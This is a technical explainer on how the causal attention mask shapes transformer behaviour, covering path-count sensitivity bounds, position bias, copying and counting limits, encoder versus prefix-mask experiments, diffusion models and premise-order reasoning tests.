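The second theorem concerns sensitivity, meaning how much the final state $y_n$ changes when the starting state $v_i$ of token $i$ changes slightly. With the indices written out for $L$ layers, the bound is

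$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i}\right\|\le C\sum_{i\le k_1\le\dots\le k_{L-1}\le n}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\bar\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight of position $t$ on position $j$, rescaled to account for normalization. When $t=j$, $\bar\alpha_{t,j}$ includes an extra 1 because a position keeps its own state from layer to layer.

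Each term in the sum is one path. Information from token $i$ moves to position $k_1$ in the first layer, then to $k_2$, and so on until it reaches position $n$. The mask allows only steps that stay in place or go to the right.

With five tokens and three layers, a path from token 1 to the last token passes through two intermediate positions, $k_1$ and $k_2$. If $k_1$ is 1, there are five choices for $k_2$. If $k_1$ is 2, there are four, and so on, which makes $5+4+3+2+1=15$ paths. A path from token 5 has to stay at position 5, so there is only one. Without the mask, $k_1$ and $k_2$ could each be any of the five positions, and every token would have 25 paths.

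The table also shows how much each token contributes to the final state if every position spreads its attention equally over all the positions that the mask allows. The fourth column includes only attention. In the fifth, each new state is half the old state and half the attention average, to imitate how layers add to existing states.

| Token | Paths with the mask | Paths without it | Share with the mask, attention only | Share with the mask, half of each state kept |
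|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 25 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 1% | 22% |

Without the mask, equal attention would give every token 20% in the fourth column. The imbalance grows with depth. Token $i$ of $n$ has $\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$ paths to the last token through $L$ layers, so with 32 layers the first of five tokens has 52,360 paths and the last still has one.

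The theorem gives only an upper limit on influence. The path count doesn't measure actual influence, because a trained network can put nearly all its weight on the one path that matters. Barbero and colleagues also simplify by treating the attention weights as independent of the input, although attention is useful mainly because its weights depend on the input.

### The tests on Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 7B

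In 2024, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of sequences such as 1111110 and the first digit of sequences such as 0111111. The correct answer was always 0. The model found the first digit much more easily than the last, and at about 300 digits it began to give the last digit as 1.

Hinting that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, as did using a sequence that alternated ones and zeros. Barbero and colleagues attribute both improvements to changes in attention. The hint's success also shows that the model still had information about the zero, so its failures without the hint may have come partly from guessing the most common digit.

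They also put the question before the digits, which removes one disadvantage of reading left to right. The wording affected accuracy, but the model still failed on long sequences.

Barbero and colleagues tested counting with four tasks: adding up a row of ones, counting the ones in a row of ones, counting the ones in a mixed sequence of about 70% ones, and counting how often a word occurs in a sentence. Accuracy fell quickly as the inputs grew, even when the model wrote out its steps. The most common answer by far was 100. In the mixed sequences, errors increased at lengths around 100, where the correct answer was about 70. The researchers suspect that the model estimated the size of the input instead of counting.

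One experiment measured collapse directly by comparing Gemma 7B's final states on pairs of prompts in which one sequence had an extra 1 at the end. When all the digits were ones, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. When the digits varied, the difference shrank more slowly with length.

Barbero and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Hints in the prompt can direct attention to the token that matters.
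- Extra tokens can break up a repetitive input. When Gemma 7B had to copy a long row of ones, a comma after every third digit kept the final states well apart.
- A sliding window, which Gemma 2 uses, lets each position attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. This limits the number of terms in the average, and so the dilution.

They also warn that storing a model's numbers with fewer digits, a common way to make it cheaper to run, would cause the collapse on shorter inputs.

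### Which of the two effects comes from the mask

Most of the collapse comes from softmax, which shrinks each token's share as the text grows, with or without a mask. Step 2 of the proof uses the mask to show that the earlier states are identical. Without the mask, each earlier state would also depend on the extra token, but that token's weight would again shrink in proportion to $1/n$. A bidirectional network should therefore collapse in much the same way.

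Barbero and colleagues also prove that a transformer with neither a causal mask nor positional encodings cannot count, because its states depend only on the proportions of the different tokens. For example, the sequences 10 and 1100 produce the same states. A single marker at the start of every text would in principle distinguish these sequences, because it makes up a smaller share of a longer text, but the difference becomes harder to detect as the text grows. A causal mask helps with counting because it lets identical tokens at different positions attend to different sets of earlier tokens.

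The mask causes the imbalance of paths, which changes the tokens' shares relative to one another, whereas dilution reduces every token's share. In an aggregation task such as a majority vote, every token should count equally, so the network has to learn attention weights that cancel the imbalance. The first-digit and last-digit results fit this explanation, but Barbero and colleagues did not run the same test on a comparable model without the mask.

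### The mask as a graph

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved how this imbalance changes as layers are added. They represent the mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from one token to another if the second can draw on the first. A center node is a token that every position can draw on, directly or through other tokens. Under the causal mask, only the first token is a center node.

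Wu and colleagues prove that in an attention-only network, the first token's share of every later state approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, while the other tokens' shares shrink exponentially. This happens because softmax never sets an allowed weight to exactly zero, so every layer moves some more influence toward the start. A sliding window slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Under a prefix mask, the influence converges on the prefix tokens as a group and each keeps at least some fixed share, so if the prefix is the problem text, no single token in it ends up with all the influence.

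Positional encodings, by contrast, favor nearby tokens. Some models subtract a penalty $m$ from the attention score for every step of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that in these models the most influential token after $t$ layers is roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With $m=0.5$, that is about 9 positions after 6 layers and 49 after 32.

They also trained small attention networks to find which of eight labeled items matched a query. Although the correct item was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks favored earlier items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. In another experiment, the correct item was always first or last during training. A two-layer network with the causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favor the first position but not the last. Without the mask, the network did not develop this preference.

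Deep language models do not depend only on their first token, though, and Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the part of each state that a layer carries over unchanged. Under their assumptions, the mask shifts influence toward early tokens, while the carried-over states and the positional encodings shift it toward recent ones. Influence therefore often follows a U shape, lowest in the middle, as in the last column of the table above.

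Herasimchyk and colleagues checked their calculated profile on ten models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, by measuring how much the prediction depended on the token at each position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the calculated and measured profiles was 0.62 when the calculation included only attention and 0.09 when it also included the carried-over share measured in each layer. They note that they have not connected this profile to mistakes on actual tasks.

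Lee's survey of December 2025 draws on the work of Wu and Barbero and their colleagues. It calls the imbalance the runway problem, because information from early tokens has more positions to pass through before the end. Lee objects to this imbalance because early words in a text are not generally more important than later ones. The survey also uses the idea to explain why pause tokens, which are blank tokens with learned states that carry no text, help more at the end of an input than at the beginning. The path count supports this explanation. In the three-layer example, adding two blank tokens after the fifth token raises the number of paths from the fifth token from 1 to 6 and from the first token from 15 to 28, so the ratio between them falls from 15 to less than 5.

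### Copying and counting in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still fail some simple copying and counting tests. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models reliably counted the occurrences of one word in a text but did much worse when counting several words at once.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured the longest row of identical items that a model could usually count exactly. Across 205 models, the median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. The median grew only 1.6-fold between the oldest and newest models, while maximum input length grew about 80-fold. Each item was followed by a separator such as a comma, so adding tokens between items doesn't remove the limit. Letting models reason before answering did not change the median either.

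Wrong answers still clustered around round numbers, but not always because the model guessed. When Gemini 3.7 Flash failed, its answer was often exactly 100 too low, with the last digit correct, so it had kept part of the count.

Dai and Fan then examined the internal layers of six models with public parameters. On inputs too long for a model to count correctly, its early layers at the last position still held a signal that rose with the true count, though no layer held the exact count. In the last layer, the signal fell as the count rose. So some information about the count reached the last position, but the later layers failed to turn it into a correct answer.

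In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in June 2026 whether GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus could exactly copy strings made from two symbols, ranging from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. They set reasoning to low for Gemini and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen. All five models made mistakes on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones. Strings with more repetition were harder to copy.

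Wen and colleagues attribute copying errors to the way models represent position. To copy the next symbol, a model can either work out that symbol's position in the original or search the original for the few symbols it has just written. The second method fails when those symbols occur in many places. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with RoPE can use the first method, but the networks they trained used a mixture of both.

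They then gave each token a row number and a column number, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line shared a column. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. At 4,000 symbols, the model with row and column numbers copied 92% of the strings correctly, and the one with ordinary RoPE copied none.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copy random text almost perfectly but often stop too early or continue too long when they copy long strings of one letter. They also prove that representational collapse is exact for some types of positional encoding, meaning that past a certain length, another repeated token does not change the prediction, however wide the network is. The proof does not cover RoPE.

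The cause is rounding. In a number format that keeps eight binary digits, a running total of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. The proof assumes that the software adds the softmax terms one by one from left to right.

Guo, Yang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies any string up to a chosen length and stops at the right place. It records each token's distance from a marker as remainders after division by several small primes, which together identify the distance. Trained models of this type were nearly perfect up to about 5,005 symbols, the product of 5, 7, 11 and 13. Both this design and Wen and colleagues' row-and-column design keep the causal mask, so the mask does not prevent a network from copying exactly.

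## Small models trained with and without the causal mask

Researchers can measure the effect of the causal mask by training the same network twice on the same examples, changing only which positions may attend to which. The mask has no parameters, so both versions have the same depth and state size. Comparing finished language models is a poor way to measure this effect, because a decoder-only model and a bidirectional one usually also differ in size, training text and training objective, any of which could cause a gap between them on reordered prompts.

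The drawback is scale. Each comparison means training several networks, so most of these networks are small and learn a single artificial task.

### An encoder that starts over for every token

In *ENTP* (short for encoder-only next-token prediction), Ewer, Chae and colleagues generate text with a network that has bidirectional attention. The network processes all the tokens so far to predict the next one, adds it to the text, and processes everything again. No position can use the token being predicted, because that token is not in the input yet.

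This takes far more computation. For the $n$th token, a decoder with stored keys and values makes $n$ comparisons in each layer, while the encoder makes $n^2$. For the 1,000th token, that is 1,000 comparisons against a million. Over a text of $n$ tokens, the total work grows with $n^2$ for the decoder and with $n^3$ for the encoder. The encoder saves only memory, since it stores nothing between tokens.

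A single-layer model can compute the same functions at the last position with or without the causal mask, because that position can attend to every token in both cases and no later layer uses the other positions' states. The proofs that each design can compute functions the other cannot therefore need at least two layers.

Both proofs use the same trick. These transformers add a position vector to each input vector, so the first two inputs become identical if they differ by exactly the right amount. An encoder then gives the same output for the first input alone as for both together, while it is easy to build a decoder that gives different outputs. The trick requires an exact match and inputs that can be any vector, whereas a language model has a fixed vocabulary. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about which design is better for text.

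### Counting pairs that depend on the last number

A more concrete task in the same study is Count3, in which the network continues a list of numbers. For a list of $n$ numbers, the next one is

$$\text{Count3}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\big|\{(i,j):\ x_i+x_j+x_n\equiv 0 \ (\mathrm{mod}\ n)\}\big| \bmod n.$$

The network counts the pairs of numbers whose sum with the last number is a multiple of $n$, then takes the remainder after dividing the count by $n$. It counts the two orders of a pair separately.

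For the list 3, 0, 1, 3, 2, $n$ is 5 and the last number is 2, so a pair has to add up to 3 or 8. Each of the two 3s makes a pair with the 0, and the 1 makes a pair with the 2. Counting both orders, there are 6 pairs. Dividing 6 by 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so the list becomes 3, 0, 1, 3, 2, 1. Then $n$ is 6 and the last number is 1, so a pair has to add up to 5. Only the two 3s paired with the 2 qualify, which makes 4 pairs, again counting both orders, so the next number is 4. Every new number changes both the target and the divisor.

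An encoder can do this with a fixed number of layers, however long the list. It first sends the length and the last number to every position. Each position then computes which number would complete its pair, attention counts how often that number occurs, and the last position adds up the counts. A decoder can't use this method because the causal mask keeps the last number from reaching earlier positions.

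Ewer and colleagues argue that a decoder of fixed width needs a number of layers that grows in proportion to the length of the list. They start from a conjecture that any method for Count3 needs either on the order of $n^2$ steps after the last number arrives, or on the order of $n$ stored values that are specific to this length. A decoder with $L$ layers and $D$ numbers per state falls short in either case:

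- If it checks all the pairs at the end, it has only about $nLD$ steps for the last position, because it cannot rework the earlier ones. To reach $n^2$ steps with $D$ fixed, $L$ has to grow with $n$.
- If it keeps a table, it needs a new one at every position, with one entry at the first, two at the second and so on. It cannot overwrite the old tables, so it has to fit about $n^2/2$ entries into the $nLD$ numbers that it stores, and $L$ again has to grow with $n$.

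Nobody has proved the conjecture, and as worded it looks too strong. Suppose every number in the list is smaller than $n$. A program could keep a running tally of how often each number has occurred and update a single entry for each new number. In the example, the tally after five numbers is one 0, one 1, one 2 and two 3s, and the sixth number only raises the count of 1s to two. The program then multiplies the count of each number by the count of its partner and adds up the products, which takes about $n$ steps. The tally is not specific to one list length.

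A fixed-width decoder still can't hold the whole tally in one state as the list grows, so the conclusion about layers may well be right even if the argument for it has a gap. Schnabel and colleagues proved a bound for MATCH3, a close relative of Count3, that supports the same idea without relying on a conjecture.

### Which networks learned Count3

Each list began with 16 random numbers between 0 and 63, and the Count3 rule generated the other 48. The training loss covered only those 48 numbers. The encoder learned the task almost perfectly. The decoder learned some regularities in the numbers but failed at the task.

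A decoder with a prefix mask over the 16 random numbers did slightly better but also failed. This is unsurprising, because a prefix mask helps only if the prefix includes the question. Here the question is the last number, which determines which pairs matter and always comes after the prefix.

Ewer and colleagues then fine-tuned three existing language models on the task. BERT, run as an encoder that recomputes from scratch for every token, learned it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B struggled, although their prompts included a short program that computes Count3. With the same prompt, Llama learned a simpler version of the task that required counting single numbers instead of pairs, so the prompt format wasn't the problem.

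The argument about layers, though, cannot explain the failure on inputs of 64 numbers. The medium-sized network has 6 layers and 384 numbers per state, so it stores about 147,000 numbers over 64 positions, while the tables in the argument would take up about 2,100 entries. The decoder probably had enough room for a method but failed because training did not find one.

An easier task shows that decoders can learn to match pairs. The network had to say whether any two numbers in a list, added to the first number, give a multiple of 128. A 6-layer decoder got 99.92% of whole sequences right, and the encoder 99.50%. Putting the decisive number first comes close to the control missing from the tests by Schnabel and colleagues, where that number always came last. But this task also fixes the divisor and asks for a yes or no instead of a count, so the order may not be the only reason it is easier.

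On more ordinary tasks, the encoder had a smaller advantage:

- It needed fewer training examples to learn addition, and after training on numbers of up to 10 digits it did better on numbers of up to 15 digits.
- After training on web text in passages of 128 tokens, its perplexity was 104.6, against 110.5 for the decoder. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 100 means that it is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely tokens.
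- On a test of which of two people or things a pronoun refers to, it was wrong 39% of the time and the decoder 44%. Guessing would give 50%.

All these comparisons match network size but not computation. The encoder does about $n$ times as much work per token, mostly to update earlier states, which the mask prevents. So the results can't show whether a decoder with enough extra layers to use the same amount of computation would have matched the encoder.

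### Deduction from if-then rules

The prefix mask avoids most of this difficulty. The model processes the problem text once under either mask, and lifting the mask at most doubles the number of comparisons between positions. Vompa and Tammet (2026) tested the prefix mask on logical deduction in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*.

Each problem lists some facts, then rules with one to three conditions, and finally a query. For example, the facts 0 and 2 and the rules "if 0 and 2, then 4" and "if 4, then 3" prove the query 3 in two steps, a proof depth of 2. The network has to predict whether the query is provable, either directly or after writing out the steps. The facts and rules come in random order, so a rule often appears before the rule that establishes its conditions.

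The standard network has 8 layers, 4 attention heads and 256 numbers per state, for about 2.2 million parameters. Labels mark each token as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion, so the network doesn't have to learn to parse. The training problems had random rules, at most 30 statements and a proof depth of at most 6. The main test used problems with a different structure, in which the statements form levels and misleading rules hide the pattern. A network that has learned only statistical shortcuts from random rules should do badly on these.

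Vompa and Tammet switched four components on and off in every combination, which makes 16 configurations:

- The prefix mask over the problem text.
- Joint training, in which the network learns to answer directly and to write out the proof for the same problem.
- Paired problems, which are near-copies of training problems with the opposite answer. They discourage shortcuts.
- Feed-forward networks, which the standard model leaves out.

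On test problems within the training limits, the prefix mask raised the accuracy of direct answers by 8.4 ± 7.1 percentage points, and of answers after written steps by 6.0 ± 4.9 points. Each gain is the average difference between the eight configurations with the mask and the eight without it, and the uncertainty is the spread across the eight pairs.

The average hides a clear pattern in the direct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each pair.

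| Other components | Causal mask | Prefix mask | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0.0 |
| Feed-forward networks | 56.8 | 62.3 | 5.5 |
| Paired problems | 58.2 | 65.6 | 7.4 |
| Paired problems, feed-forward networks | 54.2 | 52.4 | −1.8 |
| Joint training | 66.3 | 81.0 | 14.7 |
| Joint training, feed-forward networks | 64.1 | 81.4 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, paired problems | 77.7 | 85.7 | 8.0 |
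| All three | 71.2 | 86.7 | 15.5 |

Without joint training, the mask added only 2.8 points on average, and most of these networks did little better than guessing. With joint training, it added 13.9 points. Lifting the mask makes a better method possible, but the network still needs a training signal to learn that method.

Vompa and Tammet trained the configuration with the prefix mask and joint training three times from different starting values, and its accuracy averaged 76.9% with a spread of 5.8 points. A gain of 5 points in one row could therefore be chance. In all four rows with joint training, the prefix mask is ahead by 8 points or more, so the direction of the effect there is fairly certain.

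The gain shrank on proofs deeper than any in training. On proofs of depth 7 to 12, the gain for direct answers was 2.8 points with up to 30 statements and 1.0 point with up to 60. For written steps, it was 5.7 points with up to 30 statements and zero with up to 60.

Two further results suggest why the mask matters. When the network wrote out its steps, the prefix mask reduced both invented and missed conclusions. Vompa and Tammet also measured how easily they could tell from the state at each position whether a statement was provable. In deeper networks with the prefix mask, this became easier across the whole problem text. The causal mask prevents this wherever a rule comes before its facts, as in the shuffled prompt with A, B and C.

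### What more layers add

Depth had an even larger effect than the mask. With the prefix mask, joint training and paired problems, accuracy on direct answers to problems within the training limits was 85.7% with 8 layers, 96.6% with 16 and 99.3% with 24. The 8-layer network reached 97.4% when it wrote out its steps. Adding attention heads instead of layers never raised direct-answer accuracy above 93%.

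The network needed 48 layers for its direct answers to stay within one point of its answers with written steps at every proof depth, although these proofs had at most six steps. On deeper proofs, written steps remained better even with 128 layers.

More layers helped only with joint training. Without it, direct accuracy was 65.6% with 8 layers and 61.6% with 32.

Vompa and Tammet used the prefix mask for every network in these depth experiments and trained no deep networks with the causal mask, so it remains unknown whether 48 or 128 layers could make up for reading in one direction. This comparison would be the most relevant one to large language models, which have dozens of layers.

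### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models remove the causal mask from the output as well. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. It usually has bidirectional attention throughout, and its training resembles BERT's.

This freedom helps when a prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that the accuracy of ordinary left-to-right models fell significantly in this case, while that of diffusion models held steady. The diffusion models filled in the tokens they were confident about first and left the answer blank until the reasoning had settled. A left-to-right model has to write the answer before any reasoning. This limit comes from the order of the output, not from how the model reads its input.

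Diffusion models differ from ordinary ones in their training, their order of generation and their mask, so a better score doesn't show which of these helps. He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, partly separated these effects. They trained small diffusion models on puzzles, then prevented the blanks (positions not yet filled in) from attending to one another. Each blank could still attend to all the filled-in tokens before and after it. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what.

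He and colleagues conclude that the model uses the blanks as working space to develop tentative guesses about the rest of the solution. They then gave left-to-right models similar space by training them to predict several future tokens at once. This closed much of the gap, and the left-to-right models often did better than diffusion models that filled in their blanks in random order. So part of the advantage of diffusion models comes from having extra positions to compute in, which a causal model can have too. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a decoder with enough blank tokens after its input can imitate an encoder.

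### Causal attention in a better order

*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) keeps the diffusion objective but restores the causal mask. The model receives the known tokens in any order, each labelled with its position in the text, and predicts the token at a requested position. It had a higher perplexity than SEDD, a diffusion model of comparable size with bidirectional attention.

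Xue and colleagues suggest that the causal model has more to learn because its predictions depend on the order of the known tokens. For a text of five tokens, a bidirectional model has to learn 80 different predictions, one for each combination of a missing token and a set of known ones. The causal model has to learn 325, because each order of the known tokens counts separately. When they averaged the predictions over several random orders of the same tokens, the gap between the models closed. Averaging takes a forward pass for each order, so they used it only to find the cause of the gap. The result shows that, at least in this setting, the causal model does worse because it is sensitive to order.

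Left-to-right order also has an advantage. A network that predicted text from left to right learned much faster than the same network with a fixed random order, although in theory the best achievable score is the same for any order. Adding 10% left-to-right examples even improved the any-order model's performance on random orders.

*WeDLM* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts causal models to diffusion by processing the known tokens first and the blanks afterwards, with position labels to record where each one belongs in the text. A blank can then attend to every known token, including those to its right in the text, under an ordinary causal mask.

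Liu and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and trained it on a further 100 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 74.7% on ten standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, against 72.6% for Qwen3-8B and 55% to 57% for LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two bidirectional diffusion models. On difficult reasoning tests, it generated text about three times as fast as Qwen3-8B. The models were trained differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the mask. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their design is equivalent to bidirectional attention, and the known tokens still attend to one another from left to right.

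*Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at ANY-ORDER Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts groups of tokens one after another in any order. The model outperformed diffusion models at question answering, commonsense reasoning and filling gaps in stories.

*PreDiff-LM* (2026), however, converts pretrained causal models into diffusion models, and found that keeping the causal mask on the prompt but lifting it within the output reduced perplexity from 34.1 to 28.7 in a matched comparison. But *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) estimates that diffusion models, which use bidirectional attention, need over 100 times as much training computation as causal models to reach their full potential, although their peak performance is usually much higher.

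Bidirectional attention does not remove the need for several steps either. Svete and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* that diffusion models with a fixed number of steps can do no more than standard transformers. They also find that unmasked attention makes left-to-right processing harder. Imitating the causal mask exactly takes output space that grows with the square of the original amount.

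### From small networks to large ones

Experiments with small networks show that the causal mask can affect performance when everything else is equal, and they help explain why. They are much less informative about how much the mask limits a large language model. Xue and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million parameters, measured mainly perplexity and speed, and left open whether the results hold at larger scales. Vompa and Tammet used short, artificial problems and labeled the role of each token, which chatbot users don't do.

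Vompa and Tammet also tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on their deduction problems. Without written steps, the models' accuracy on the test with levels and misleading rules fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, at a proof depth of only 2. Vompa and Tammet's own network, which has 2.2 million parameters and uses a prefix mask, reached 85.7% on problems of depth up to 6. The same network with the causal mask, joint training and paired problems reached 77.7%, so most of its lead over the large models came from training on this one task, not from the prefix mask.

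A prefix mask would also be awkward in a chat model, because each new message adds to the problem text and so changes the states of all the earlier messages. A provider would lose much of the saving from stored keys and values, so a gain of a few points on reasoning problems would have to justify a much higher cost per conversation.

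## Tests that shuffle the premises of a reasoning problem

Users can't remove the causal mask from a finished language model, but they can reorder the information in a prompt. A set of premises implies the same conclusions in any order, so a model that regularly solves logic problems in one order and fails them in another is reacting to the order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured this in OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro. These models are now several generations old, but later work on premise order usually starts from this study.

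### Logic problems with the rules in five orders

The problems are about a person called Alice and use made-up words. Each prompt lists rules such as "If kere and riff, then tess", then facts such as "Alice is riff", and ends with a question, such as whether Alice is wozz. A rule has one to three conditions, and the proof takes 4 to 12 rules. The answer is always yes, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. Chen and colleagues therefore asked for a written proof and counted it as correct only if every step was valid.

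The test had 200 problems for each number of rules. Each problem appeared in 15 versions, with the rules in five different orders and 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules that the proof doesn't need. This made 27,000 prompts.

To measure disorder, they used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the rules in the prompt with the order in which the proof uses them:

$$\tau=\frac{(\text{pairs of rules in proof order})-(\text{pairs in the opposite order})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

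Four rules make six pairs. If the prompt lists the rules in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, four pairs are in proof order and two are reversed (2 before 1, and 4 before 3), so $\tau=(4-2)/6\approx 0.33$. The order 2, 4, 1, 3 has three pairs of each kind, so $\tau=0$. Proof order gives 1 and complete reversal gives −1. At $\tau=0.5$, three quarters of the pairs are in proof order. The measure ignores which rules depend on each other, so swapping two unrelated rules lowers it as much as swapping two consecutive steps.

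The table gives the results for proofs with 12 rules and no distracting rules, as percentages of 200 problems. Most of the remaining errors were invented rules.

| $\tau$ | GPT-4-turbo: correct | GPT-4-turbo: "cannot be proved" | GPT-4-turbo: invented facts | PaLM 2-L: correct | PaLM 2-L: "cannot be proved" | PaLM 2-L: invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof order) | 96.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
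| 0.5 | 76.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 74.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |
| 0 | 82.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 65.5 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| −0.5 | 84.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 59.5 | 1.5 | 29.0 |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 1.0 | 30.0 |

The two weaker models did badly even with the premises in proof order and almost never succeeded in any other order. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30% to 2% or less, and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 16.5% to 0.5% or less. Order mattered much less for short proofs. With four rules, GPT-4-turbo scored about 99% in every order.

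Distracting rules widened the gap between orderings. With 12 necessary rules and 5 distracting ones, GPT-4-turbo scored 80.5% in proof order and 49.5% at $\tau=0.5$. With 10 distracting rules, it scored 57.5% and 33.0%.

### Why reversal can be easier than partial disorder

Chen and colleagues found that the models tended to use the rules in the order the prompt listed them. When the next rule did not apply yet, a model sometimes made up the missing fact. For example, when the rule "If B then C" comes before anything that establishes B, the model may write that Alice is B. Invented facts were the most common error overall.

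If the rules are in completely reversed order, a solver can use them from top to bottom by working backward from the question. It finds the rule that concludes "wozz", then the rules that establish its conditions, and so on back to the facts. If the rules are only partly out of order, a solver can't go straight through the list working either forward or backward, because the next useful rule could be anywhere.

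GPT-4-turbo's errors fit this account. Its accuracy was 8 points higher at complete reversal than at $\tau=0.5$, although it invented both facts and rules slightly more often. The whole gain came from a drop in answers claiming that the conclusion could not be proved, from 10.5% to zero. With 200 problems per setting, chance can move a score by about five points, so the ranking of its other scores means little. But on problems with 12 rules, it scored lowest at $\tau=0.5$ whether there were 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules.

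PaLM 2-L, on the other hand, got steadily worse as the order moved away from the proof, as if it could only work forward.

Chen and colleagues also placed the necessary rules at the beginning, middle or end of a list with 10 distracting rules, and PaLM 2-L's accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points. No prompt in the logic test was longer than about 300 tokens, so input length is unlikely to have caused the drop.

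### Reordered grade-school problems

Chen and colleagues built a second test, R-GSM, from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They took problems with at least five sentences and reordered all but the last, making small wording changes to keep the grammar correct. They kept 220 pairs in which the original and the reordered version have the same answer.

GPT-4-turbo solved 94.1% of the original problems and 85.0% of the reordered versions. Scores fell from 86.4% to 79.5% for PaLM 2-L, from 80.5% to 69.1% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

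These drops overstate the effect of a typical reordering. To save work, a program tried each problem's possible orders one by one until a model got one wrong, and the researchers used that order if it left the correct answer unchanged. This favored orders that cause failures, so a random reordering would probably have lowered accuracy less. The logic problems do not have this bias because their orders did not depend on any model's answers.

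The scores also combine losses and gains on individual problems. Chen and colleagues' percentages imply that GPT-4-turbo failed 21 reordered problems whose originals it had solved, and solved one whose original it had failed. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 52 and gained 18, so part of its result is instability that has little to do with whether the new order was better or worse.

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and converts it all to 5-dollar bills. He ends up with 240 bills. In the reordered version, the sentence about the lost bills comes after the one about the conversion. All four models failed on this version, and one subtracted 10 from 300 to get 290.

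Chen and colleagues attribute 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors of this kind to overlooking the order of events. Most stories present events in the order they happened, so training on ordinary text would encourage a model to assume that order. A person reading quickly could make the same mistake, so R-GSM partly tests how well a model handles stories told in an unusual order.

### Whether the mask could cause the drop

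Chen and colleagues suggest two causes: the models' left-to-right design and reasoning habits learned from text. Their study cannot separate the two because it compared already trained models without changing the attention mask or the training text.

Vompa and Tammet attribute the effect to the models' design, citing Chen and colleagues' result as evidence that models with a causal mask are sensitive to premise order. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that models cannot "look ahead" to premises that come after they are needed.

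The causal mask keeps the states of early premises from including information from later ones, as in the shuffled prompt with A, B and C. But the models wrote their proofs after the whole prompt, so they could attend to every premise while writing. Limited depth was not much of an obstacle either, because the models ran new forward passes for each step of the proof.

The layout of the prompts weakens the explanation further. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, all the facts come after all the rules, so the model's state at a rule cannot record whether the rule's conditions hold, even when the rules are in proof order. These prompts remove the advantage that the forward order had in the A, B and C example, where the fact came first.

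The causal mask could still make it harder to choose the next rule. When the rules are in proof order, the next rule to use is the next one in the list, but when they are shuffled, the model has to search for a rule whose conditions it has already established. With a causal mask, it has to do this search at the position where it writes the step. A prefix mask could let the states of the rules depend on the facts, so that the model in effect marks some rules as usable before the proof begins.

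Vompa and Tammet's experiment supports a modest effect of this kind. Their small networks trained only on premises in random order, so they could not have learned to rely on proof order, yet a prefix mask still improved the proofs they wrote. However, Vompa and Tammet measured overall accuracy, not the difference between a good order and a bad one.

Another test suggests that decoder-only models can use text in a scrambled order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of written reasoning and measured whether models could still extract the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not change. This task is easier than writing a proof because the lines already contain the intermediate results.

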